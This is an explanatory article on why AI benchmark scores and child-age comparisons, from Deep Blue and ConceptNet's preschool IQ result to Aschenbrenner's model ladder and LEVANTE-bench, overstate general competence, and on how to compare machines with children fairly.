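# How Narrow AI Task Performance Compares with Sustained General Competence

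## What a test score shows and what general competence requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems pass many tests that people pass only after years of growth or schooling, including bar examinations and olympiad mathematics. Newspapers and AI companies often describe such a result by saying that the system thinks like a four-year-old or a doctoral student. This comparison implies much more than the score shows. A four-year-old who solves a puzzle can also find the bathroom, notice that her mother is cross and quickly learn a new game. A doctoral student can work on a problem for a month without supervision. Whether a machine with the same score could do anything comparable is a separate question, and people have argued about how to answer it for about as long as computers have existed.

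The evidence usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A school spelling test is a simple benchmark, since every pupil gets the same words and is marked the same way. Many of the systems that first did well on benchmarks were narrow, meaning that engineers had built or trained them for one kind of task, just as a spam filter is built only to sort mail. An ability is broader than success on one task, because it is a lasting capacity that explains success on many. A child who has memorized one picture book can recite it as fluently as a child who can read, but cannot read another book, a street sign or a birthday card.

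General competence means doing well across varied tasks, including ones nobody prepared for. A good school caretaker repairs the boiler he knows and also works out what to do about bats in the roof. Sustained competence holds over long tasks, repeated attempts and changing conditions. Few people who can cook one good dinner for friends could run a restaurant kitchen through a winter of late deliveries and sick colleagues.

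Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does on one occasion under one set of conditions. Performance can understate competence, as when a pianist with cold hands plays badly a sonata she knows well, or overstate it, as when a lucky guesser scores above his knowledge. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) takes an example from the early literature on intelligence testing, in which an English vocabulary test has very little construct validity as a measure of intelligence in a child who grew up speaking Spanish. The score may accurately count the English words the child knows, but the examiner is wrong to treat it as a measure of the child's intelligence.

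### Why success at chess was expected to bring the rest

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) reckoned that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write out by hand a program that could converse like an adult, so he proposed a quicker way, which was to program the mind of a child and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so the starting program might be fairly simple. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again, in a faster version of natural selection. All the adult skills would grow out of a single capacity to learn. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views. He did not know whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things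 and naming them, and he thought researchers should try both.

Mathematicians and programmers tended to play chess well and so took it for a good test of intelligence, as the historian Thomas Haigh explains in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote a chess program in the late 1950s. In 1957, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* entry, Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In a 1958 speech, which Roitblat quotes, Simon and Newell said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

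Reaching that conclusion from chess requires a further premise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of the field, tried to isolate it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He found it stated openly by Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, who held that all intelligent behaviour is of the same general type. Newell, Shaw and Simon had likewise grouped theorem proving, scientific discovery, chess and the understanding of English prose as difficult problems on which one program might shed light. If these activities lie on one continuum, progress in any of them is progress in all of them; otherwise, a program that plays champion-level chess may be able to do nothing else.

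### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

A computer beat the world chess champion thirty years later than Simon had predicted. IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in a match that ended on 11 May 1997, a year after he had beaten an earlier version 4–2. According to the American Physical Society, Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about three. Murray Campbell, one of its makers, says in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that his team prepared for the rematch by doubling the size of the machine and building more knowledge of good and bad positions into special-purpose hardware.

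Deep Blue's abilities were of no use outside chess. "Deep Blue only plays chess," Campbell says, and even a small change in the rules would have required his team to build a new system. A club player who learns of a new castling rule will play somewhat worse at first but can still play. Deep Blue also didn't move its own pieces. In the second game, Campbell sat opposite Kasparov and moved them.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a better claim to have learned its game. Go allows close to 130,000 continuations after the first two moves, compared with 400 in chess, and AlphaGo used deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to concentrate on promising positions. But it had learned only Go. It could not play chess or discuss the game it had just won, and amateurs later found ways to beat other superhuman Go programs. DeepMind's team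 reached chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a later system called AlphaZero, but that system still played only board games.

Computers won at chess without general intelligence, although Douglas Hofstadter had argued in 1979 that winning would require it. Roitblat explains that this was possible because chess, like Go, is a well-structured problem, with a fixed set of moves, a definite goal and a position that both players can see in full. Once people had turned chess into a search through a tree of moves and replies, the machine needed only to search the tree well. Deep Blue could produce the same result as a human champion for entirely different reasons, and only the human's reasons applied beyond chess.

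### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) observed in *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. In checkers, for example, physically moving the pieces turned out to be harder for a machine than choosing the moves. Researchers now call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

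Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, and perhaps less than a hundred thousand to improve abstract thought. Older skills are more refined and less conscious, so they feel effortless but are hard for engineers to reproduce. Reasoning feels hard because it evolved recently and we still do it clumsily. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on much older sensorimotor knowledge.

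This explanation is plausible but rather loose. Recognising faces and voices is a very old ability, yet software now does both well, so evolutionary age alone cannot explain the order in which machines master tasks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox mainly reflects which problems AI researchers have found worth working on, and that it does little to predict which will be solved next. Even if he is right, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. A test whose items were chosen because they challenge clever adults may therefore miss much of what competence requires. Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, remarked that early AI researchers equated intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging.

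### The first-step fallacy and the AI effect

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952 but became disappointed with the field. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes what he called the fallacy of the first step. Going from doing a task badly to doing it correctly is usually a much bigger step than going from not doing it at all to doing it badly. People overlook this when they see a computer do badly something that no computer could do before, and assume that with patience it will come to do it well.

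Bar-Hillel planned to tell a conference in October 1967 that a chess program that plays the first six or seven moves well may be unable to play the rest of the game. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT announced that a colleague, Richard Greenblatt, had written a program that played as well as a talented player with two years' experience. Bar-Hillel publicly conceded that he seemed to have been wrong. Later he went to MIT and played the program himself. It replied with standard opening moves, each within a second or so, until he deliberately played a tenth move that no expert would recommend. The program then ran for about a minute and a half and blundered so badly that the game was effectively over.

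One game played by someone with a stake in the result is weak evidence about a program. The player's method was still excellent, because he steered the game into positions where stored openings could no longer help the program and watched how it played.

Dreyfus popularized the idea. In *What Computers Can't Do* he treated Simon's forecasts as another case of the "fallacy of the successful first step", a phrase he quoted, and described a recurring pattern of success with simple tasks, then great expectations, then failure with complicated tasks. Forty years later, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he compared the optimists to someone who climbs a hill and concludes that he will reach the sky if he keeps going.

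The fallacy is real, but it undermines only predictions of success. It does not support predictions of failure, which Dreyfus also made. He cited the lack of a computer chess champion as one sign that AI was in trouble, and suggested that machines were near the limit of what they could do. Computers did go on to master chess, but the rest of Simon's forecast, that success would spread from chess to everything else, did not follow.

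Defenders of AI complain that critics move the bar whenever a machine clears it, a pattern known as the AI effect and summed up in the quip that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Haigh's account of chess in Live Science complicates this charge. He says that as programs grew strong at chess, people stopped treating the game as a measure of intelligence instead of crediting the programs with it. But he dates this change to the 1970s, some two decades before Deep Blue's victory, and says it happened because the techniques that made programs stronger at chess plainly had nothing to do with general intelligence. Roitblat defends later shifts in the same way, as a tacit recognition that solving a problem does not show that general intelligence solved it.

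That defence is sound if the critic can point to a flaw in the test that would exist no matter who passed it, but it is too convenient if the only new fact is that a machine passed. A critic can avoid the suspicion by stating before the test what result would count as evidence, and what it would be evidence of.

### Systems that are neither narrow nor general

Campbell told AI Business in 2022 that the AI systems of the day "tend to be very narrow", but that no longer describes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A single frontier model can translate, draft contracts, write software and answer questions about medicine without being rebuilt for each task. Its performance is uneven, however, far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others, which researchers call a jagged profile. Calling such a model "general" therefore assumes a competence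 that testing would need to establish.

One interpretation is that this breadth is a property of the text on which the models train. The Association for Psychological Science's *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, a column from the time of the language model GPT-3, compares asking whether such a model is intelligent to asking whether a university library is. GPT-3 is long out of date, and newer models can write working software, which a library cannot. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a system can cover an enormous range of topics for reasons quite unlike those that make a person widely capable.

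Deep Blue accepted only chess positions, so its users knew not to rely on it for anything else, such as medical advice. A frontier model gives a fluent answer to almost any question, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones, so its users cannot see where its competence ends.

### Five inferences from a score to sustained general competence

Someone who argues from a test result to sustained general competence has to make five inferences:

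1. From a score to an ability. The system got these items right, so it has the ability that the test's makers set out to measure.
2. From one ability to others. It has this ability, so it has the others that usually accompany it in people.
3. From familiar tasks to new ones. It does well on the kinds of task it has met before, so it will do well on kinds it has not.
4. From short tasks to long ones. It succeeds at tasks of a few minutes, so it will succeed at tasks of days or weeks.
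5. From tests to real work. It succeeds under test conditions, so it will succeed where the work is actually done.

Not every purpose requires general competence. Roitblat accepts benchmarks when the benchmark task is itself the goal, as in reading radiographs. A hospital that wants only this does not need to know whether the system can also do unrelated tasks.

People usually grant all five to a human test-taker without noticing. Intelligence testing began that way. When the Paris schools asked Alfred Binet, early in the twentieth century, to find the pupils who would need extra help, he and Théodore Simon could not measure intelligence directly, so they looked for signs of it, such as memory, language and the ability to follow directions. These signs were somewhat useful because the pupils were all children with similar minds and broadly similar lives. As Roitblat puts it, testers assume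 that a person has human intelligence and measure how much, whereas with a machine they must first establish whether it has any. Even for people, granting all five is generous, because intelligence tests predict school grades only weakly.

Inferring ability from a test score is fairly safe for a person because a person can memorise only so much. Twenty hours of practice raise a score on the SAT, the American college admission test, by 115 points, according to College Board figures that Roitblat cites. A language model may have trained on more past papers and practice questions than any candidate could read in that time, and a test-taker with the answer key scores as well as one who knows the subject. Roitblat calls it a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent, to infer from a correct answer how the system reached it. Strictly he is right, but by the same rule a doctor could not infer an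 infection from a fever. People can reasonably infer a cause from its effect when they can rule out other causes. For a test score, they need items on which memory and understanding would lead to different answers, much as Bar-Hillel did at the tenth move.

In people, abilities also tend to occur together. Scores on different intelligence tests correlate moderately, so a good result on one is some evidence about the rest. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess at championship level without any of the abilities that usually accompany that skill in people. An examiner also knows that any adult candidate has coped with unfamiliar situations since infancy, and interprets the score accordingly. A model has no such history, and its makers may not know in detail which tasks its training already covered.

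Success on a short task is also weaker evidence of sustained competence in a model than in a person. Someone who reasons well for an hour has almost certainly kept a plan going for a month, because school and ordinary life demand it, and remembers in the morning what they decided the night before. A model that answers a short question well may never have had to carry a decision from one day to the next, and how much it retains can depend on the software around it.

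In real work, the problem is seldom defined in advance. An employer who hires on examination results relies on the new recruit to find out what the problem is and to ask when the instructions make no sense. On a benchmark, people have already done much of this. Roitblat cites a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues that compared the diagnoses of a language model working alone with those of physicians, some of whom had the model to help them. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the instructions for the model that worked alone, while the physicians who used it wrote theirs in a few minutes, with no training in how to do so. Roitblat attributes the difference between the groups to the quality of the instructions. If that is right, a hospital that installed the model without the people who wrote the researchers' instructions could not expect the same diagnoses.

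## Reading a claim that a machine has reached a child's level

Comparisons between machines and children come in four kinds. Some convert a test score into a mental age, the age at which the average child gets that score. Others are claims that a system has passed a single milestone, such as a false-belief test. That test requires predicting what a person with a mistaken belief will do, and most children pass it at about four. Forecasters often compare successive machines to a series of ages or animals, so that one model is likened to a preschooler and a later one to a teenager. Critics of AI more often make the reverse claim, that a machine is still worse than a toddler.

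In July 2013 the University of Illinois at Chicago (UIC) published two articles reporting that a program called ConceptNet 4 was about as smart as the average four-year-old. They describe the same experiment in almost identical text, but one is headlined *Computer smart as a 4-year-old* and the other *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old*. To choose between the headlines, a reader has to know how a score is converted into an age.

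### How a score becomes a mental age

To compute a mental age, a tester needs norms, which are tables showing how a large sample of children of each age scored on the test. She looks up the age at which the average score equals the child's score. If the average eight-year-old scores 40, a child who scores 40 has a mental age of eight, whether he is six or ten.

The Chicago psychologist L. L. Thurstone considered the concept of mental age a failure. *The Mental Age Concept* (1926) pointed out that testers were using two definitions that give different answers. The usual one is the definition above, and the other is the average age of all the children who get a given score. If eight-year-olds average 40, the children who score 40 may still include bright six-year-olds and struggling twelve-year-olds, and their average age will generally not be eight. Thurstone compared this to the table on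 a drugstore scale, which lists the average weight for each height but can't be read backwards to find the average height for each weight.

Both definitions break down for adults. Average scores stop rising somewhere in the teens, so if sixteen-year-olds and forty-year-olds have the same average, a person who gets that score has a mental age of sixteen, forty and every age in between. Thurstone credited the journalist Walter Lippmann with exposing the absurdity of saying that the average adult had a mental age of twelve or thirteen. Lippmann's series of articles on intelligence tests began with *The Mental Age Of Americans* (1922). "Thinks like a doctoral student" cannot be a mental age, because the average person does not perform like a doctoral student at any age.

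Thurstone instead proposed reporting a child's percentile among children of the same age. An eight-year-old might do better than 70% of eight-year-olds and 50% of ten-year-olds. Modern IQ scores also compare a child with others of the same age, setting the average at 100. This works well for people, but a machine has no age group, so the tester has to choose one for it.

### ConceptNet on a preschool IQ test

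*Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment behind UIC's headlines. The researchers gave ConceptNet 4 the verbal part of the WPPSI-III, an intelligence test for children between four and about seven. ConceptNet was a store of everyday facts that web users had supplied to an MIT project. Each fact joined two concepts by one of about twenty relations, as in "a fawn is a deer". A companion program, AnalogySpace, compressed these facts into a table of numbers that scored how well a concept and a possible answer went together.

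A psychologist normally reads the questions aloud to a child. ConceptNet could not follow an instruction such as "Finish what I say", so the researchers wrote just under 500 lines of code to turn each type of question into a query. Given "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?", the code recognised a why-question, removed the opening words and reduced the rest to two concepts, "put sunscreen" and "summer". AnalogySpace scored the possible answers, and the code returned the highest-scoring one that expressed a cause, a use or something similar. The answer was that sunscreen is used for a box. The same method produced the correct answer that we have refrigerators to store food, but it also produced the answer that food is in the refrigerator after someone has swallowed it.

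The code supplied some of the common sense as well as translating the questions. ConceptNet answered "blue" to almost every question about colour, including the colour of snow, until the researchers wrote a special routine for such questions. They developed their methods on their own questions to avoid tailoring the code to the real test, but acknowledged that the score still reflects both ConceptNet and their code.

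Ohlsson, a psychologist, marked the answers using the test's official guide. Norms then converted the marks on each subtest into a scaled score from 1 to 19, with an average of 10 for a child's age and a standard deviation of 3. Strict marking counted only ConceptNet's top answer, while relaxed marking took the best of its top five. The publisher keeps the real questions secret, so the researchers made up the examples below.

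| Subtest | Question in the same style | Strict score at age four | Relaxed score at age four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 | 11 |
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 | 14 |
| Word Reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 | 7 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ___ | 13 | 19 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 | 7 |

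The standard verbal IQ combines Information, Word Reasoning and Vocabulary. ConceptNet's strict scores add up to 30, the total for a child who is exactly average on all three, and the norms for four-year-olds convert that into an IQ of 100. Four was the age at which the result came out average. The system's IQ fell to 88 when the researchers treated it as a five-year-old and to 72 when they treated it as a seven-year-old.

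The result depended on which subtests were used. An examiner may use any three, as long as two of them come from Information, Vocabulary and Word Reasoning. The standard set put ConceptNet at the 50th percentile of four-year-olds. Replacing Word Reasoning with Similarities raised it to the 79th, while replacing Vocabulary with Comprehension lowered it to the 21st.

Physics Today's *Computer at MIT matches verbal reasoning ability of a 4-year-old* (2013) credited the system, ConceptNet, with verbal reasoning, although Word Reasoning was one of its two worst subtests. The researchers had encouraged such headlines by calling their preliminary report "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System". That title is accurate about the IQ score but is easily mistaken for a claim about the system's mind. In 2015 the researchers wrote that the large differences between subtests strongly suggest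 that the result does not show that ConceptNet has a four-year-old's verbal abilities. Robert Sloan, a computer scientist on the team, told UIC that such uneven scores in a child might be a sign that something was wrong.

ConceptNet's mistakes were also unlike a child's. One practice item gave three clues to an animal: it has a mane if it is male, it lives in Africa, and it is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's five best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. A child might well say "tiger" but would hardly say "farm", though either would count as one wrong answer in an IQ score.

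Gizmodo's *No, we didn't just create an AI* rejected the claim that ConceptNet had reached a four-year-old's level because the system had no body, no self-awareness and no experience of living in the world. These objections would hold even if ConceptNet had answered every question perfectly, so they don't help judge how well it handles verbal questions. Its uneven subtest scores are a better objection because they come from the test itself.

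### Two profiles with the same total

A single age is a useful summary of a child because subtest scores usually rise together. A year of talking, playing and going to school improves both vocabulary and comprehension. A teacher who knows only the total score can therefore make a fair guess about the subtest scores.

Suppose a test has five subtests, each marked out of 20. The average two-year-old scores 2 on every subtest, and the average rises by 2 points with each year of age, so the average six-year-old scores 10 on each and 50 in total. A child and a program both score 50.

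| Subtest | Child's score | Age at which it is average | Program's score | Age at which it is average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 10 | 6 | 18 | 10 |
| Similarities | 11 | 6½ | 18 | 10 |
| Information | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Word Reasoning | 9 | 5½ | 2 | 2 |
| Comprehension | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 6 | 50 | 6 |

The child and the program both have a correctly calculated mental age of six. The child could follow a story written for six-year-olds, while the program could define every word in it but be unable to explain why a character was hiding. A mental age of six is four years too low for the program's Vocabulary score, four years too high for its Comprehension score, and accurate only for its Information score.

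### Milestones, ladders and toddlers

A milestone claim compares a machine with children on one task, using the age at which children usually manage it, rather than on a total score. Doctors ask parents whether a toddler has started walking because a delay can be a sign of other problems. A toy robot's ability to walk isn't evidence about its other abilities. Ohlsson and colleagues offered three questions that an average eight-year-old could answer and that, as far as they knew, no system of the time could answer reliably. One was what to do if you see a strange grown-up lying in the street. Current chatbots answer such questions easily, but an eight-year-old who knows the answer can also go and get help.

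A ladder compares a series of machines with a series of living things. Moravec based his on computing power. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argued that AI improves about as fast as the hardware available to researchers, and estimated how much computing power they would need to match a human brain. He expected robots with roughly a lizard's mental abilities by 2010, doing chores such as vacuuming and taking out the garbage, and robots with human abilities by 2040. The chores were his estimate of what a machine with about as much computing power as a lizard's nervous system could do for people, not examples of what lizards can do.

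Chess shows that such a scale only loosely fits particular tasks. Moravec (1998) writes in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that chess machines became world champions with about a thirtieth of human computing power. He thought this supported his scale, since Garry Kasparov's brain could plausibly be about one thirtieth efficient at chess. That may be true, but anyone can explain away a mismatch by choosing an efficiency that makes the numbers agree.

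The best-known recent comparison of AI models to children of different ages is in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 work by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He compared three of OpenAI's language models to a preschooler (GPT-2, from 2019), an elementary schooler (GPT-3, from 2020) and a smart high schooler (GPT-4, from 2023). For GPT-4 he had exam results, and it beat most high schoolers on the SAT and on advanced placement exams. For the earlier models he went by what would have been impressive in a child of that age. GPT-2 could write a semi-coherent paragraph about the American Civil War in the best of ten attempts but could barely count to five, a combination of abilities that no preschooler has. Aschenbrenner called such comparisons "difficult and flawed" but found them informative.

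The reverse claim uses a child to show how little a machine can do. Moravec (2003) recalled in *Robots, After All* that robots of the 1960s took hours to find and move a few white blocks on a black table, and did it unreliably, "much worse than a toddler". BabyVision, a benchmark that compares AI models with young children on simple visual tasks, has prompted similar claims more recently. One such failure refutes the claim that a machine can do everything a toddler can, but it does not show that the machine is less capable than a toddler overall, just as one success did not show that ConceptNet was as capable as a four-year-old.

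### The case against ranking all minds on one line

Most of these comparisons rest on the idea that every mind has a place on one scale, with insects near the bottom, people higher up and superintelligent machines at the top. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model and attribute it to writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, describes AI as starting far below a human baseline, reaching it and eventually passing all of humanity combined.

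To put minds on such a scale, someone would have to list every type of task, decide how much each one counts and combine the results into a single number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no correct way to do this. One set of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as reasonable, would give it a quite different number. For the child and the program with the same total, counting Vocabulary twice puts the program ahead by 68 to 60, while counting Comprehension twice instead puts the child ahead by 60 to 52.

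The weights would matter much less if one underlying capacity produced success everywhere, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists. Making sense of a cluttered room, grasping a cup, noticing that a friend is upset and solving a word puzzle all take intelligence, but it is far from clear that they take the same capacity. Even if IQ scores go along with wider abilities in people, that doesn't show that they would in machines.

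One proposal treats intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are a great many possible goals and environments, a mind can do well in some and badly in others. The proposal labels human minds "familiar" and AI, with its uneven abilities, "strange". A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, as people have with optical illusions. Neither that mistake alone nor a high IQ score shows whether the program has general intelligence.

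An older result gives their argument some support. Ohlsson and colleagues mention a 1960s program for solving visual analogies that scored between just below the median for ninth-graders and just above the median for twelfth-graders, depending on the version. That result and ConceptNet's don't belong on one scale, because the tests were different and the older program's author had built it for analogies, while ConceptNet's creators had probably never considered the questions it faced. Putting them on one scale would imply that AI had fallen from a high-school level to a nursery-school level in fifty years.

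The argument does not rule out every ranking. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede a similar point when they say that a chess machine is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure. They also make their argument conditional on how weakly abilities correlate with one another, which researchers can measure.

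### What a rough ordering can forecast

A defender of ladders can accept that the scale is crude and still find it useful. Similarly, governments use price indexes to adjust pensions, though no household buys exactly the basket of goods an index tracks. Aschenbrenner used his ladder in much the same way, to suggest how far AI might go next.

The ladder works well as a ranking of OpenAI's models. GPT-4 was better than GPT-2 at almost everything anyone tried, so they come out in the same order under nearly any weighting of the tasks. Children are harder to place on it, because GPT-4 was better than most high schoolers at examinations but, as Aschenbrenner said, still couldn't do some other things. He attributed most of these gaps to its makers having "hobbled" the model, for instance by giving it no tools, and thought that the raw intelligence was mostly there. Researchers can check this by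 supplying what is missing and testing again. Until they do, anyone who accepts his explanation can credit every success to the model's intelligence and blame every failure on something that kept the model from showing it.

Aschenbrenner's forecast starts from computing power. Training GPT-4 took roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and better algorithms added to the gain. He expected more computation and better algorithms to bring a further combined gain of about 100,000 times in the four years after GPT-4. From this he inferred that models would make another jump by 2027, as large as the one from preschooler to high schooler, and that it was "strikingly plausible" that they could do an AI researcher's work by then.

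Extrapolating trends of this kind has worked before. The best models' scores on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, rose from about 5% to 50% in roughly a year, well above the top of the range that professional forecasters had given. That is a good reason to take his trend lines seriously. But that forecast was about scores on a named test, so it didn't require matching the models to a human age. He also predicted that models would soon master GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and anyone can check that prediction without knowing what a doctoral student is like.

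Aschenbrenner uses the ages as a scale, treating the distance from preschool to high school as one unit and adding another. Nobody has measured that distance, and Thurstone's objection applies beyond high school, because average scores level off at about the age when people finish it. The later levels on Aschenbrenner's scale are doctorates and professional expertise, which result from training and selection rather than age. An August 2024 critique in Lawfare listed the high-schooler comparison as his first leap of faith, because his argument takes it as a baseline.

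If models can do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner will have been right about the most important part of his forecast, though the models might still be unable to do something a preschooler does every morning.

### Questions to ask of any such claim

A claim that a machine has reached a child's level needs a named test and norms that someone has collected. Ohlsson and colleagues describe a program from 2003 that scored at or slightly above the human average on nine of twelve "IQ tests" taken from books and websites, but they could not tell whether anyone had carefully established the human average on those tests.

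The meaning of a claim that a machine has reached a child's level depends on which children provided the comparison, and on who chose the age group and when. The American norms for the WPPSI-III came from about 1,700 children, a figure that Ohlsson and colleagues took from Wikipedia. A ladder of developmental levels may not be based on tested children at all. The ConceptNet team reported results for ages four, five, six and seven, but a company could try all four and announce only the most flattering.

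A total score is hard to interpret without knowing which subtests went into it and the score on each. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system should look first at the lowest score, especially if the work depends on that skill. For example, a high vocabulary score isn't enough for a parent choosing a program to answer a child's questions about what is safe to put in her mouth.

A machine's score can depend on which version of the system took the test, and perhaps on who was operating it. The ConceptNet team tested two releases, and the newer one had only about 5% more concepts in AnalogySpace. Under strict marking at age four, the older release scored 19 on Similarities and the newer one 13, a drop of two standard deviations. The researchers also tried Cyc, another large store of everyday knowledge, but could get it to answer only a few of their practice questions. They thought people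 trained to use Cyc might have done better.

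## Running the same test on machines and children

The ConceptNet team compared a machine with published averages for children. Researchers can learn more by giving children and machines the same items and looking at individual answers, provided both have a fair chance to show what they can do. A three-year-old who can count to ten will fail a counting test that requires her to write numerals. A machine can fail for equally irrelevant reasons, or succeed because someone made the test easier for it than for a child.

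Developmental psychologists have long worried that infants may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, because infants cannot follow instructions or explain themselves. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers neglect this problem when they test machines. He argued that before concluding that a machine lacks an ability, they should check whether a superficial constraint hid it. He calls a comparison that equalizes such constraints "species-fair." Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each.

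In practice the comparison has six steps:

1. Choose the ability, and tasks that measure it in children.
2. Adapt the items so that a machine can receive them.
3. Match the instructions and the practice.
4. Choose the form of the answer.
5. Run the machine repeatedly.
6. Compare total scores, then which items are hard, then which errors each side makes.

### The ability and the items

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, on tasks that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had also done. The children's answers, more than 300,000 of them, came from the Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), a project that gives researchers in different countries the same tests and pools the results. In Colombia 1,020 children took the tests at school, in Germany 339 took them at home, and in Canada 188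 took them in a laboratory.

| Task | What the child has to do | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Match a word to a picture | 4 |
| Sentence understanding | Match a sentence to a picture | 4 |
| Math | Recognise and compare numbers, do arithmetic and fractions | 4 |
| Theory of mind | Say what a character in a story believes or feels | 2 to 4 |
| Matrix reasoning | Find the piece that completes a 3×3 pattern | 4 |
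| Mental rotation | Tell a turned shape from its mirror image | 2 |

Psychologists had already checked the reliability and validity of these tasks with children, a step most AI benchmarks lack. But Tan and colleagues chose the six tasks from a larger set partly because vision-language models could take them. They also dropped the math items in which a child marks a place on a number line, since those were not multiple choice. Such choices are hard to avoid, but they favour the models, because skills that a model cannot attempt in the chosen format do not lower its score.

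Adapting test items for a model can make them easier or harder. A child hears a theory-of-mind story bit by bit and has to remember it, whereas a model receives the whole story at once and can refer back to any part. But the researchers also resized every image to 512 by 512 pixels, which may have removed some detail.

### Instructions and practice

*Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) re-examined a finding that language models process nested sentences less reliably than people do. In a sentence such as "The dogs that the girl who the teachers know feeds are hungry", the reader has to connect "dogs" with "are" across two clauses, one nested inside the other. Volunteers in psychology experiments usually get an explanation and some practice. The people in the earlier research had received instructions and substantial training, while the models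 had received neither.

Lampinen put a short prompt (the text a user gives a model) before the test sentences. Although the prompt contained much less than the training people had received, large models then did better than those people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that people might have done no better than chance on the difficult sentences at first. The original comparison had measured the effect of training as well as the grasp of grammar.

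Experimenters can also err by helping the machine too much. Tan and colleagues tried many prompts before their main test and found that the choice of prompt strongly affected small models' scores. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen family scored 29.6% on math with a plain prompt and 57.0% when asked to reason step by step. On vocabulary, asking it to reason step by step lowered its score from 71.8% to 48.2%. If experimenters report the best prompt for each task, they give the machine the kind of help a pupil would get from a teacher who reworded every question until he answered correctly.

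The researchers used the same minimal prompt for every model and task, which was even-handed but probably understated some models' abilities. When told it was an expert, one mid-sized model scored 12.7 points higher on matrix reasoning, but a smaller model from the same family scored 20.3 points lower. The researchers also capped the length of replies. In preliminary trials, some small models reached the cap while still reasoning and never gave an answer, and the cap may also have lowered larger models' scores on the harder puzzles.

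### The form of the answer

An image classifier usually has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When it calls a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus, the answer looks foolish to people because they could have said "stripes". Firestone discusses experiments in which people saw odd images like this one and were given a choice of labels. They could usually pick out the label the machine had given. Part of the apparent difference between people and machines came from people being free to answer in their own words.

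Most of the models in LEVANTE-bench had to reply in a structured text format containing a letter and a reason. The smallest ones could not produce this format reliably, so Tan and colleagues accepted a bare letter from them, since the test would otherwise have measured formatting. The format made little difference for five models that could produce both. Their accuracy across all six tasks averaged 46.9% with a bare letter and 45.7% with the structured reply.

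Children and AI agents, programs that act over many steps, don't have to put an answer into words if they take a test by acting. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2022) used a simulated arena where a player has to find and reach food, with tests taken from experiments on animals. They compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI agents, and also with the two agents that had scored highest in a 2019 competition.

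The children and the agents did about equally well at simple navigation. The children were much better at taking a detour around an obstacle, working out by elimination where the food was, and keeping track of food that had gone out of sight. Both groups did badly on tests that required using a tool. Children of that age use tools every day, so their failure suggests that the tests or the controls kept them from showing this ability. Without the children's scores, a reader would naturally have concluded that the agents failed because they lacked the ability.

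The agents and the children were tested in the same arena, but their preparation differed. The agents' developers had trained them for this environment, while the children had years of experience looking for hidden things. The agents are also an older kind of system than today's general-purpose models, so the study's method is now more useful than its scores.

### Repeated runs

A model may answer the same item differently from one run to the next, so a single run can overstate or understate its ability. Tan and colleagues ran each model at least ten times on the English version and shuffled the answer options between runs.

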